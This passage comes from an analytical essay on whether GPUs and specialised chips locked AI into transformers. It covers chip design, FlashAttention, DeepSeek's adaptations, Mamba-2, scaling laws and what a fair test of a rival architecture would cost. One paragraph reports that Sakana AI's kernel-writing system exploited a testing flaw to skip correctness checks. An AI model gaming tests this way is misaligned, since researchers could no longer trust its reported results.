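A rival explanation is that neural networks won on merit. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then computation gets cheaper, and a more general method that can use it overtakes them. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then beat the earlier statistical methods. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

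If Sutton is right, symbolic AI did not lose by accident. But his argument compares learning with hand-written knowledge, and transformers, recurrent networks and capsule networks all learn, so it doesn't explain why one of them should beat the others. He also treats computation as a single resource that gets steadily cheaper, when in practice some kinds have become cheaper much faster than others. He mentions that the chess program used special hardware, so even that success came partly from a method and a machine that suited each other.

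More computation was not always enough. Coates and colleagues used their GPUs to train a second network, with 11 billion weights, about six times as many as the one that had learned to recognise cats. Its best neuron for detecting cats was right 69% of the time, compared with 73% in the smaller network. They wrote that they had not yet found an architecture that made good use of the extra size.

Both explanations predict that neural networks would take off once GPUs became cheap, so the fact that they did doesn't favor either one. The explanations differ when two methods could both use more computation, but only one can use the kind that today's chips provide. A fair test would measure both operations and running time. Suppose a new architecture reached the same accuracy as a transformer with half the operations, but took three times as long on a GPU. The transformer's lead would then be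 due to the chip. If the new architecture needed more operations as well, different hardware would be unlikely to make it competitive. This test is still incomplete because it ignores the time and energy that any conventional chip needs to move data. A method that reuses its data well therefore has a real advantage, which depends only partly on which chips happen to be available.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) was wrong to warn that chips optimised for transformers might hold back text diffusion. Google used the method a year later in DiffusionGemma, which is itself a transformer and runs fast on GPUs, as its arithmetic intensity would suggest. The model works on 256 tokens together, so the chip reuses each weight many times. Writing one token at a time for a single user is more like multiplying a matrix by one vector, which uses each weight only once.

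Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the transformer became the default because GPUs made it the easiest choice, and contrasts it with the brain, where different regions have different structures. Hooker also points to the brain, which runs on about as much energy as an electric shaver. The comparison with the brain is a reason to think that other designs are possible, but it doesn't show that any of them would outperform a transformer on GPUs or other hardware.

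Hooker concedes much of this. She writes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" of whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and that she isn't trying to persuade readers that deep neural networks are the wrong path. She does claim that specialised chips make it more expensive to leave the mainstream, and Barham and Isard's work supports that claim. None of these cases establishes that anything better than the transformer has lost out for this reason.

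### Making it cheaper to try something else

Hooker's remedies follow from this more modest claim. They aim to make it cheaper to try many neglected ideas, so that nobody has to know which is best. Hardware is the difficult part. She estimated in 2020 that a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and that companies would design one only for a use they expected to last more than three years. She therefore wants sustained public as well as private funding for riskier hardware, such as chips that calculate inside the memory itself and so move much less data. She doubts that even large programmes will be enough, since hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop. Chips that users can reconfigure after purchase already exist, but they are less efficient and very laborious to program.

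Software costs less to change than hardware. Hooker proposes programming languages that let researchers describe a calculation without tying it to one chip, programs that automatically tune code for the chip it runs on, and tools that show how an algorithm would perform on several kinds of hardware. Compilers have made some progress. *The Next 700 Accelerated Layers* describes a compiler that turns mathematical formulas into GPU kernels and often matches or beats highly tuned libraries, but Barham and Isard's tests suggest that compilers did not perform this well on every operation.

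Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, prefer to make the successful chips more general. They worry about a loop in which hardware helps certain algorithms dominate and companies then build even more specialised hardware for them, as they now do for transformers. Their precedent is the GPU, which could run neural networks only because its makers had made it programmable enough for work other than graphics. But more flexible circuits take up space that could have been used for multiplying matrices. The manufacturer's chip would therefore be slower for the models its customers run today, while much of the benefit would go to researchers with untested ideas.

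## Chips designed for transformers, and models designed for chips

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg worry about a feedback loop between chips and models. A chip company finds out which calculations take the most time in the models its customers run most, and designs its next chip to speed those up. The new chip makes the same kind of model cheaper to train and run, so customers build more of them. Researchers also adjust their new models to suit the chip. The company then designs the following chip for the models its customers are now running.

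Models change much faster than chips. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh writes that new hardware takes two to three years to develop, the same figure Hooker gave, and that its software needs more time to mature, while algorithms often change within weeks or months. A chip that engineers start designing around the models of late 2026 will have to run those of 2029. They can more safely assume that those models will use matrix multiplication than that they will use any particular form of attention. Because chips take so long to develop, researchers do most of the adapting, as typewriter makers did when they adopted the keyboard that typists already knew.

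### What chipmakers changed

Chipmakers designed circuits for multiplying matrices before the transformer existed. Google began using its first TPU in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. The chip performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as the CPUs and GPUs of its day. The networks used to test it were of the kinds that made up 95% of Google's demand, and none was a transformer. NVIDIA's tensor cores came out in 2017, the same year as the transformer, so NVIDIA could not have designed them for it.

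Chipmakers also moved from 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, then 8 and 4, because neural networks tolerate rounding well. Halving the bits halves the data that the chip has to move, and the multipliers take up less space. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, has only two or three decimal digits of precision but covers the same range as a 32-bit number, because training involves some extremely small numbers. NVIDIA's H100 GPU of 2022 added 8-bit arithmetic, along with software called the Transformer Engine that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer. The 8-bit arithmetic can speed up any network that multiplies matrices and tolerates the rounding, not only transformers.

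Attention had more influence on memory, because a transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token. A document of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 52 gigabytes for a single user, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA kept the same arithmetic speed in the H100's successor, the H200, but raised the memory to 141 gigabytes. In the Blackwell Ultra GPU of 2025, it changed a small part of the chip specifically for attention, doubling the speed of exponentials, which softmax needs in large numbers.

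### From GPUs to chips that hold a single model

Companies have tried several degrees of specialisation:

| Hardware | What the circuits fix | What it cannot run, or runs badly | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Matrix units, beside general-purpose circuits | Runs almost anything, but slowly without matrix multiplication | The usual choice |
| Google's TPU | Larger matrix units, with less around them | The first version could not train; 44% of PyTorch functions failed in tests published in 2023 | Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs |
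| Etched's Sohu | The transformer's sequence of operations | Convolutional, recurrent and state-space networks | Etched sells a more flexible chip instead |
| Taalas's HC1 | The weights of one model | Every other model | AMD bought Taalas in November 2026 |

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. By its count, an H100 has about 270,000 circuits for multiplying and adding, each made of 10,000 transistors, so they use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Etched blamed the low share mainly on the need to support many kinds of model. This overstates how much space is wasted, because much of a GPU consists of memory and connections that a transformer also needs. Etched expected that supporting only transformers would let it fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip and keep 90% of them busy, compared with about 30% on a GPU. It claimed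 that eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s.

Sohu could not have run the models that choose Instagram's advertisements, or AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Etched wrote that its chips would be "useless" if state-space models or anything else replaced transformers. It thought this unlikely, partly because a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu, making up a twentyfold difference in speed. Etched also argued that specialisation made economic sense, because if a model costs $10 billion to run, a saving of 1% would pay for a chip project of $50–100 million.

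Etched, the company that had bet most openly on lock-in to transformers, then pivoted to chips that support a variety of architectures, according to Deutscher (2026), *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*. After three years of work, Etched delivered its first rack in July to the trading firm Jane Street and announced that its systems were already running "non-transformer designs" (Etched, 2026). Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) attributes the systems' speed to circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage and to memory that many chips share. Neither feature depends on attention. Etched may have decided that customers would not risk buying a chip for only one architecture, now that developers were mixing attention with other layers.

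Taalas took specialisation further by building a model's weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Its first chip contains Llama 3.1 8B. According to Bajic in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, it produces 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times the speed of the best alternative, with a tenth of the power. Users can change how much text the model reads and add small adjustments to its weights. But such a chip cannot run a different model, as Lilly (2026) points out in *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon*. Compressing most of the weights to 3 bits also lowered the quality of the answers, and Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old when the chip appeared in February 2026.

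A Taalas chip ties its owner to one model, but it doesn't necessarily tie the industry to transformers. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. If that also holds for a state-space model, a developer could change architecture when it replaced its chips. A recurrent model might suit such a chip better than a transformer, since the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the text.

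The large chipmakers are adding such designs to their product lines while keeping their GPUs. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs. It completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to Park (2026, in Korean). In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license technology from Groq, another maker of specialised chips, for a reported $20 billion. It unveiled a chip based on that technology three months later, according to SiliconANGLE. A company with both kinds of chip can sell specialised chips for established models and GPUs for everything else.

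### How FlashAttention reorders attention

On the model side, the most influential adjustment was *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which sped up attention by reordering its calculations without changing the model's mathematics. A straightforward program computes a relevance score for every pair of tokens and writes this table of scores to the chip's main memory. It then reads the table back to apply softmax, writes out the resulting table of weights, and reads that back to add up the values. For 8,192 tokens, with two bytes per number, each table takes 134 megabytes, so writing and reading both tables moves about 537 megabytes. If each vector has 128 numbers, the queries, keys, values and output together take only 8 megabytes.

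FlashAttention avoids storing the table of attention scores. It loads a block of queries, keys and values into the small, fast memory on the chip, computes their scores, adds their contribution to the output and moves on to the next block. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on a total over all positions, which isn't complete until the last block. The program therefore keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results after each block.

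Suppose three positions score 2, 1 and 0, and the program has processed only the first two. The total so far is e² + e¹ ≈ 10.1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The third score adds e⁰ = 1, bringing the total to 11.1. The program multiplies the output so far by 10.1/11.1, or about 0.91, and adds the third position's value, weighted by 0.09. The weights are now 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, exactly as if the program had calculated them all at once.

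Dao, Fu and colleagues measured FlashAttention's effect on a GPT-2 model reading 1,024 tokens. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The number of operations rose by 13%, because during training the program recalculates scores instead of storing them. Many approximate forms of attention had cut operations without running faster in practice. FlashAttention made it harder for them to compete, because exact attention now ran much faster.

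Even attention needs new kernels to keep this advantage when the hardware changes. The second version of FlashAttention reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75%, but by then the chip had been out for about two years. Good kernels for less popular operations could take much longer to arrive.

### DeepSeek's adjustments to its GPUs

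DeepSeek changed its model's architecture to suit its chips. Zhao, Deng and colleagues describe how the company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China to comply with American export rules. The connection between GPUs in the same machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, and connections between machines were slower still. Many of the model's layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token uses eight of them. If these were on eight different machines, the program would have to send the token to all eight. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. A trade restriction therefore helped shape the architecture, and theories of path dependence are about historical accidents of this kind.

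DeepSeek also trained the model largely with 8-bit numbers. In smaller tests, this kept the loss within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training. It compressed the stored keys and values to 70 kilobytes per token, about a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. Zhao, Deng and colleagues then asked for changes to future chips, including more precise addition of 8-bit products, because the H800's matrix units rounded the running sums too much. If NVIDIA makes such changes, its next chip will suit DeepSeek's models even better.

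In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), Yuan, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek reduced how much of a long text each token looks at. Each token uses three sources:

- summaries of the whole text, one for every 16 tokens
- 16 blocks of 64 tokens that look most relevant
- the latest 512 tokens

With 65,536 tokens, this comes to 4,096 + 1,024 + 512 = 5,632 items. Full attention would read 11.6 times as many. The model selects whole blocks because GPUs read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. An attention layer contains many parallel copies of the operation, called heads. DeepSeek made groups of heads share the same blocks so that the chip loads them only once for each group.

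On A100 GPUs, the method ran up to nine times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the forward pass and up to six times as fast on the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The 27-billion-weight model that DeepSeek trained with it also scored slightly higher on general tests than one with full attention, averaging 0.456 against 0.443. So designing the method to fit the chip did not reduce accuracy here. But the comparison doesn't show whether choosing scattered tokens would have worked even better, because such a method would have been too slow on a GPU to be worth training.

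### Rewriting recurrence as matrix multiplication

Mamba, a state-space design from 2023, gave each number in its memory a separate rate of decay. This made it flexible, but its main calculation had to run on the chip's general-purpose circuits instead of its matrix units. On an A100, the general-purpose circuits can perform about 19.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth of the matrix units' 312 trillion.

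Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, solved this in Mamba-2 by giving all the numbers in one head's memory the same rate of decay, aₜ, at each step. If Bₛ sets how input xₛ enters the memory and Cₜ how the layer reads it out, the output at step t is

yₜ = Σₛ≤ₜ (aₜ · aₜ₋₁ ⋯ aₛ₊₁)(Cₜ · Bₛ) xₛ

The dot product of Cₜ and Bₛ works like that of a query and a key, except that the layer multiplies each score by the decay since step s instead of applying softmax. The program can therefore compute a whole table of scores by multiplying matrices, as attention does.

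Doing this for the entire text would make computation grow with the square of the text's length, as it does in attention. Mamba-2 instead divides the text into chunks, uses the table within each chunk and passes only the memory from one chunk to the next. A text of 4,096 tokens in chunks of 256 needs only 16 sequential steps. Dao and Gu found the new layer two to eight times faster than Mamba's, and its memory could be eight times larger with little slowdown.

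Dao and Gu restricted each head to a single rate of forgetting because this made the network fast, not because they had found separate rates useless. A head could no longer forget some things quickly while keeping others for longer. Different heads can still have different rates, and the larger memory makes up for some of the loss. Still, the chip influenced which recurrent network people went on to study.

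### Transformers or matrix multiplication?

Most of this hardware favours matrix multiplication rather than transformers. Matrix units existed before transformers, Mamba-2 uses them too, and Etched gave up on the one chip that would not have run other architectures. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg write in their SIGARCH post that programmers now convert all kinds of problems into chains of matrix multiplications to make use of decades of work on compilers and chips. They warn that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be converted this way.

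The kind of computation a more interpretable design needs therefore matters for safety, because it affects how well the design would run on existing chips. A network with layers people could follow would run well if it still multiplied large matrices. A system that searched through explicit rules, taking a different path for each input, would leave most of a GPU idle. It would need either different hardware or an advantage large enough to outweigh the slowdown.

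Some features of current hardware and software do favour the transformer in particular, such as faster exponentials, larger memories and, above all, carefully tuned kernels. But someone can write kernels for a rival too, whereas a design that avoids matrix multiplication is poorly suited to the circuits themselves. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest that hardware has become too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches as they emerge. Sohu would have failed that test. GPUs pass it, but they run very different designs slowly, which might discourage people from using them that way.

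Chips can also multiply matrices without multipliers. Stella Nera, a research chip that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite, uses table lookups and additions instead. If this worked at scale, the hardware could change a great deal while the models stayed much the same.

### Chips based on pulses and oscillators

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when a simulated neuron sends a pulse. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's neuromorphic chip. The model's weights are limited to −1, 0 and 1, so it can replace the usual matrix multiplication with addition and subtraction. In preliminary results, it generated text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU,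 with half the energy. These results are encouraging for small devices, but frontier models are thousands of times larger and run on much more powerful GPUs.

Unconventional AI, a start-up that has raised $475 million, wants to compute with oscillators, devices that emit a signal at regular intervals. *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* (Deutscher, 2026) describes six models that generate images using between 1,024 and 16,384 linked oscillators, which are simulated on ordinary hardware. The company trained the models on two standard collections of images at most 64 pixels across. Un-0 is evidence that such a system can learn to make small images, but its power savings remain a prediction until someone builds the chip and measures them.

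These projects also face a loop like the one Barham and Isard described, because software rarely supports hardware that few people use. Intel had to find a language model that suited Loihi 2, and Unconventional AI had to invent its own.

### AI systems that write kernels

AI may be solving the software half of this problem. In early 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks in which a model must write a faster GPU program for a piece of PyTorch code. The best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. In 2026, *CUDA Agent*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported a model trained for this work. It beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in KernelBench's two easier groups and on 92% of those in the hardest group, which consists of whole networks.

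Kernels for GPUs are easier for models to write because the training data contains many examples. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) is more relevant to anyone who wants to move away from standard hardware, because it also covers Meta's own chip, for which there is little public code to learn from. Its system wrote correct versions of 160 PyTorch operations for that chip and for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Meta reports that this cut development time from weeks to hours. Such a system could also supply missing functions, which were a common reason for failure when Hooker and her colleagues moved software to TPUs in 2023.

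However, automatic tests can be fooled. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code, then found that its system had exploited a flaw in the testing program to avoid the check for correct answers. The risk is greater for a new architecture, since researchers may not know what results to expect and could wrongly attribute good or bad results from a faulty kernel to the architecture itself.

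Automated kernel optimization also helps the transformer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%. Experts had already spent years on those kernels, so an architecture with no fast kernels could gain far more, as Barham and Isard would have with capsules. But better software cannot make an operation efficient if it does too little arithmetic on each byte it moves.

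## Scaling laws and the cost of a fair test for a rival

Even with fast kernels, a new architecture has to show that it works at the size of a frontier model. Developers of transformers can estimate the result of a large training run before they pay for it. They train many smaller models, fit a scaling law to the results and extend the curve. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text outside the training data, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited weights and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, and together they make up the reducible error. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

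Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 transformers and used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. Two years later Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published numbers fitted it poorly. Their own estimates differ most in the term for data:

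| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.817 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the newer estimates, its loss should be 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so ten times the computation would allow about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. The loss would then fall to about 1.92, and the reducible error would shrink by a third.

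A company can therefore compare the price of a larger run with its likely result. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. The inventors of an untested architecture have no such curve, since the four fitted constants other than E could all be different for their design. They would be asking for the same money without being able to forecast the result. More transformer runs make the transformer's curve more reliable but teach developers little about the rival, as in Cowan's learning model.

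### Why small tests mislead

The obvious solution is to train a small version of the rival and a small transformer and compare them. But the better design at a small size may be the worse one at a large size. Suppose the reducible error of an invented rival is 10% higher than a transformer's in a pilot run, but falls faster as computation grows. If its exponent is better by δ, then with k times the pilot's computation its error is 1.1·k^(−δ) times the transformer's. The two are equal when

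k = 1.1^(1/δ)

The rival overtakes at about 117 times the pilot's computation if its advantage is 0.02, about 14,000 times if it is 0.01, and about 190 million times if it is 0.005.

If the pilot used 10¹⁹ operations, a typical size for academic work, the first rival would overtake at about 10²¹, which a university could probably test. The third would need about 2 × 10²⁷. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay. So the third rival would still be behind at the frontier, and a developer who rejected it would lose nothing for now.

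The difference between these cases is hard to measure. If computation increased a hundredfold, an advantage of 0.02 would shrink the gap from 10% to almost nothing, which careful researchers would notice. An advantage of 0.005 would shrink it only to 7.5%, and a slightly wrong learning rate (the size of each training step) could hide a change that small.

A rival design can also be worth having even if it never overtakes the transformer. On the newer Chinchilla estimates, a design with 10% higher reducible error can make up the difference with about 70% more computation. Customers who wanted some other property of the rival might pay for that extra computation.

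### Comparisons across scale

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best architecture changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, mixes attention and convolutions. Its small version scored 66.2 on a set of language tests, against 65.3 for the ordinary transformer, but its largest version scored 78.3 against 81.5. The ordinary transformer improved fastest overall as computation increased, although it was not always the best at a given size.

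Performer replaces attention with an approximation that takes less compute. Its loss improved by only 2.7% when the model grew from about 220 million to 740 million weights, while the transformer's improved by 8.4%. However, Tay and colleagues closely followed a training recipe developed for T5, Google's transformer, and gave every model the same number of training steps. Some of the other designs might have scaled better with recipes developed for them.

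Three years later a recurrent design did much better. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modern version of the long short-term memory (LSTM) network that was popular before 2017. They trained models of 80 million to 7 billion weights in 672 runs, using up to 8.5 × 10²² operations per run. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformers at every compute budget they tested.

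Their explanation is that xLSTM's recurrence needs fewer operations than attention, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When they plotted loss against the number of weights for the best model at each budget, both architectures fell close to the same line, so a weight was about as useful in one as in the other. The difference in operations should grow with the length of the text.

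This time the transformer had to use xLSTM's training recipe. It also followed the design of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, and three of the five researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The study is still good evidence that recurrent models can keep up with transformers over a wide range of sizes. Its largest run used about a thousandth of 10²⁶ operations, so applying its results to frontier models requires further extrapolation. A lead at a single size, such as the one Lahoti and colleagues measured for state-space layers, is weaker evidence than a scaling curve.

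Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability either. In Tay and colleagues' results, the largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same loss as an ordinary transformer with 738 million weights but scored ten points lower on the harder language tests. An average over all tokens can hide a weakness that affects only a few of them, such as trouble recalling a name from much earlier in the text.

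### How much the transformer gained from scale

The transformer itself would have looked less impressive in a small enough test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with a classic LSTM in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To reach a loss of 5.3, which is very poor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, and about 77 times as much at the amount of computation typical in 2017. These ratios imply that the exponents differed by roughly 0.03, slightly more than the largest advantage in the invented example.

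They also trained a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, including newer activation functions and ways of representing a token's position. Its loss was higher than the modern transformer's but fell at almost the same rate, so years of improvements like these had lowered the transformer's scaling curve without making it much steeper.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 budget on the trend line for notable models, though the top models that year used far more. At this budget, they estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient since the LSTM of 2012. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between weights and data contributed 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed about 2.6. Measured in logarithms, so that the factors add up, the first two changes account for 88% of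 the gain, and the benefits of both grow with scale.

Their models had at most 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the sizes they tested, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results instead of running new experiments, estimated the transformer's contribution at only about sevenfold, or a fifth of the gains over nine years. But that estimate is a single average, so it would miss much of an advantage that keeps growing.

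If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers had a good reason to leave the LSTM, and the transformer's success was not a historical accident. Their result gives much less reason to stay with transformers now, because an architecture with a slightly steeper scaling curve could have a similarly large advantage at frontier scale yet look unremarkable in a university's experiments. They point out that some designs may even do worse in small tests and better in large ones.

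### The tuning gap

A rival is also at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning the settings used to train transformers. These include the learning rate, the number of examples per step and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Settings that work well for a transformer may work badly for another network. If researchers tune the rival only at its smallest size, the same settings may suit it less well as it grows, which would make its scaling curve look too shallow.

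Gundlach and colleagues call this problem the burden of optimality. They found very little published work on how to scale up LSTMs, and accept that a thorough search for settings might have narrowed the gap they measured. Researchers used to train LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to stop it from memorising a small data set. Gundlach and colleagues had plenty of data, so they turned dropout off, and the LSTM improved materially.

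Experts have misjudged the transformer in the same way. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws and concluded that developers should put most of a larger compute budget into more weights and relatively little into more data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow together. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the 2020 models and partly to a warm-up period, with a low learning rate, that Kaplan and colleagues had kept at the same length for every model. The factor of 3.7 above is the estimated penalty for following the old advice at 2023 budgets. The mistake took two years to correct even though the transformer was the most popular architecture in the field. Researchers might take much longer to find a mistake of that size in a rival architecture that only a few dozen people work on.

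The tuning gap is a form of increasing returns, since each group that trains a transformer makes good settings easier for the next group to find. Enough work would close this gap, unlike a real disadvantage in the rival's design. But an outsider who sees a rival perform poorly can't tell whether the cause is the design or the tuning.

### Which gains would carry over

Know-how seems to matter more than computing power in recent progress. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls to about a sixth each year. Epoch AI, a research group, says the method estimates statistically how much of the trend in capabilities is explained by more training computation, and attributes the rest to better software. Different assumptions can change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten, according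 to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Kaplan goes further, saying that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because developers need a great deal of computation to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Both estimates include improvements that have nothing to do with attention. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured some of these separately by training small models with recipes and public data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer recipes made training 3.7 times more efficient, and the newer data, which a rival could also use, made it 12 times more efficient.

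Patel and Han found that the two kinds of gain were mostly independent, since a simple sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Their figures for computation suggest more overlap. The newest data and recipe together gained 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas fully independent gains of 12 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44. A rival with the best data might therefore lose less from an old recipe than 3.7 suggests. However, all the recipes were for transformers, so nobody has shown in this way that a recurrent network would benefit equally from the data.

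The table sets out what a recurrent rival could probably inherit, judging by the part of the system that each improvement affects.

| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12 times at small scale, 2019–2025 | Mostly |
| Better tokenizers | About 1.7 times | Yes |
| Splitting layers into experts | About 2 times | Probably, because the experts are separate from attention |
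| Activation functions, normalisation and optimisers | Less than 2 times each | Partly, after new tuning |
| Balance between weights and data | 3.7 times at 2023 budgets | The method would, but the best balance may differ |
| Position encodings and attention kernels | Small, or a saving of time only | No |

Beck and colleagues' xLSTM alternates recurrent layers with the same kind of small network that a transformer uses, so it can adopt improvements to that network unchanged.

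Gains at the frontier may transfer less easily to other architectures. Patel and Han suspect that the main benefit of research on models was to make very large training runs possible, by stopping gradients from exploding and computers from running out of memory. One such fix normalises attention's queries and keys, so it has no direct use in a network without attention. A recurrent network might become unstable for different reasons, which its developers would discover only in a large, expensive run.

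Progress that applies only to transformers compounds, even if it is a small share of the total. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold a year and a third of that gain, measured in logarithms, applies only to transformers. After three years without comparable work, a rival would be a sixth as efficient as it could have been, and after five years about a twentieth. The transformer's lead may also be growing faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A rival that starts in 2026 and needs two years of tuning has to beat the models of 2028.

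### What a fair test would cost

A convincing test would have to include post-training as well as pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that companies compare their models by loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards better prediction of text as the main source of progress. But loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. In the figures that 机器之心 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on an index of capabilities (137 against 149). A rival with an excellent loss could still respond badly to post-training, and its developers would have to post-train it to find out.

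Developers could train the rival with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and stop if its scaling curve was too shallow. Together, the three runs would use 11% of the computation of a frontier-sized run of 10²⁶ operations. Three attempts at each size to find good settings would raise the total to a third.

Assume that a chip averages 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour. The 10²⁶-operation run would then cost about $174 million and the full series of tests about $58 million, excluding post-training and salaries. All 672 of Beck and colleagues' runs would have cost around $560,000. Academic groups can afford the smallest runs on the curve, but only large companies can routinely pay for the largest.

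Whether a company should pay for the test depends on what it expects to gain. If the rival halved the cost of training, it would save $87 million on the first 10²⁶ run, and more on every later one. The company could also spend less than $6 million on the two smaller sizes before deciding whether to continue. So once someone has a promising small result, a large gain in efficiency is unlikely to go untested for long. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Some may have tested rivals at large scale and kept the results private.

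The calculation is much less favourable for an architecture that is about as efficient as the transformer but easier to understand. Its developer would pay the same $58 million, accept the same risk of failure and save nothing on training.

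## Capital, researchers and expectations

The companies that could most easily pay for such a test have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres for their present models. Those chips can be a reason to stay with the present approach, since a company that owns working chips only has to pay to run them. The money already spent is not itself a switching cost, though people often cite it as a reason why AI can't change course.

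### Why a paid-for cluster delays a switch

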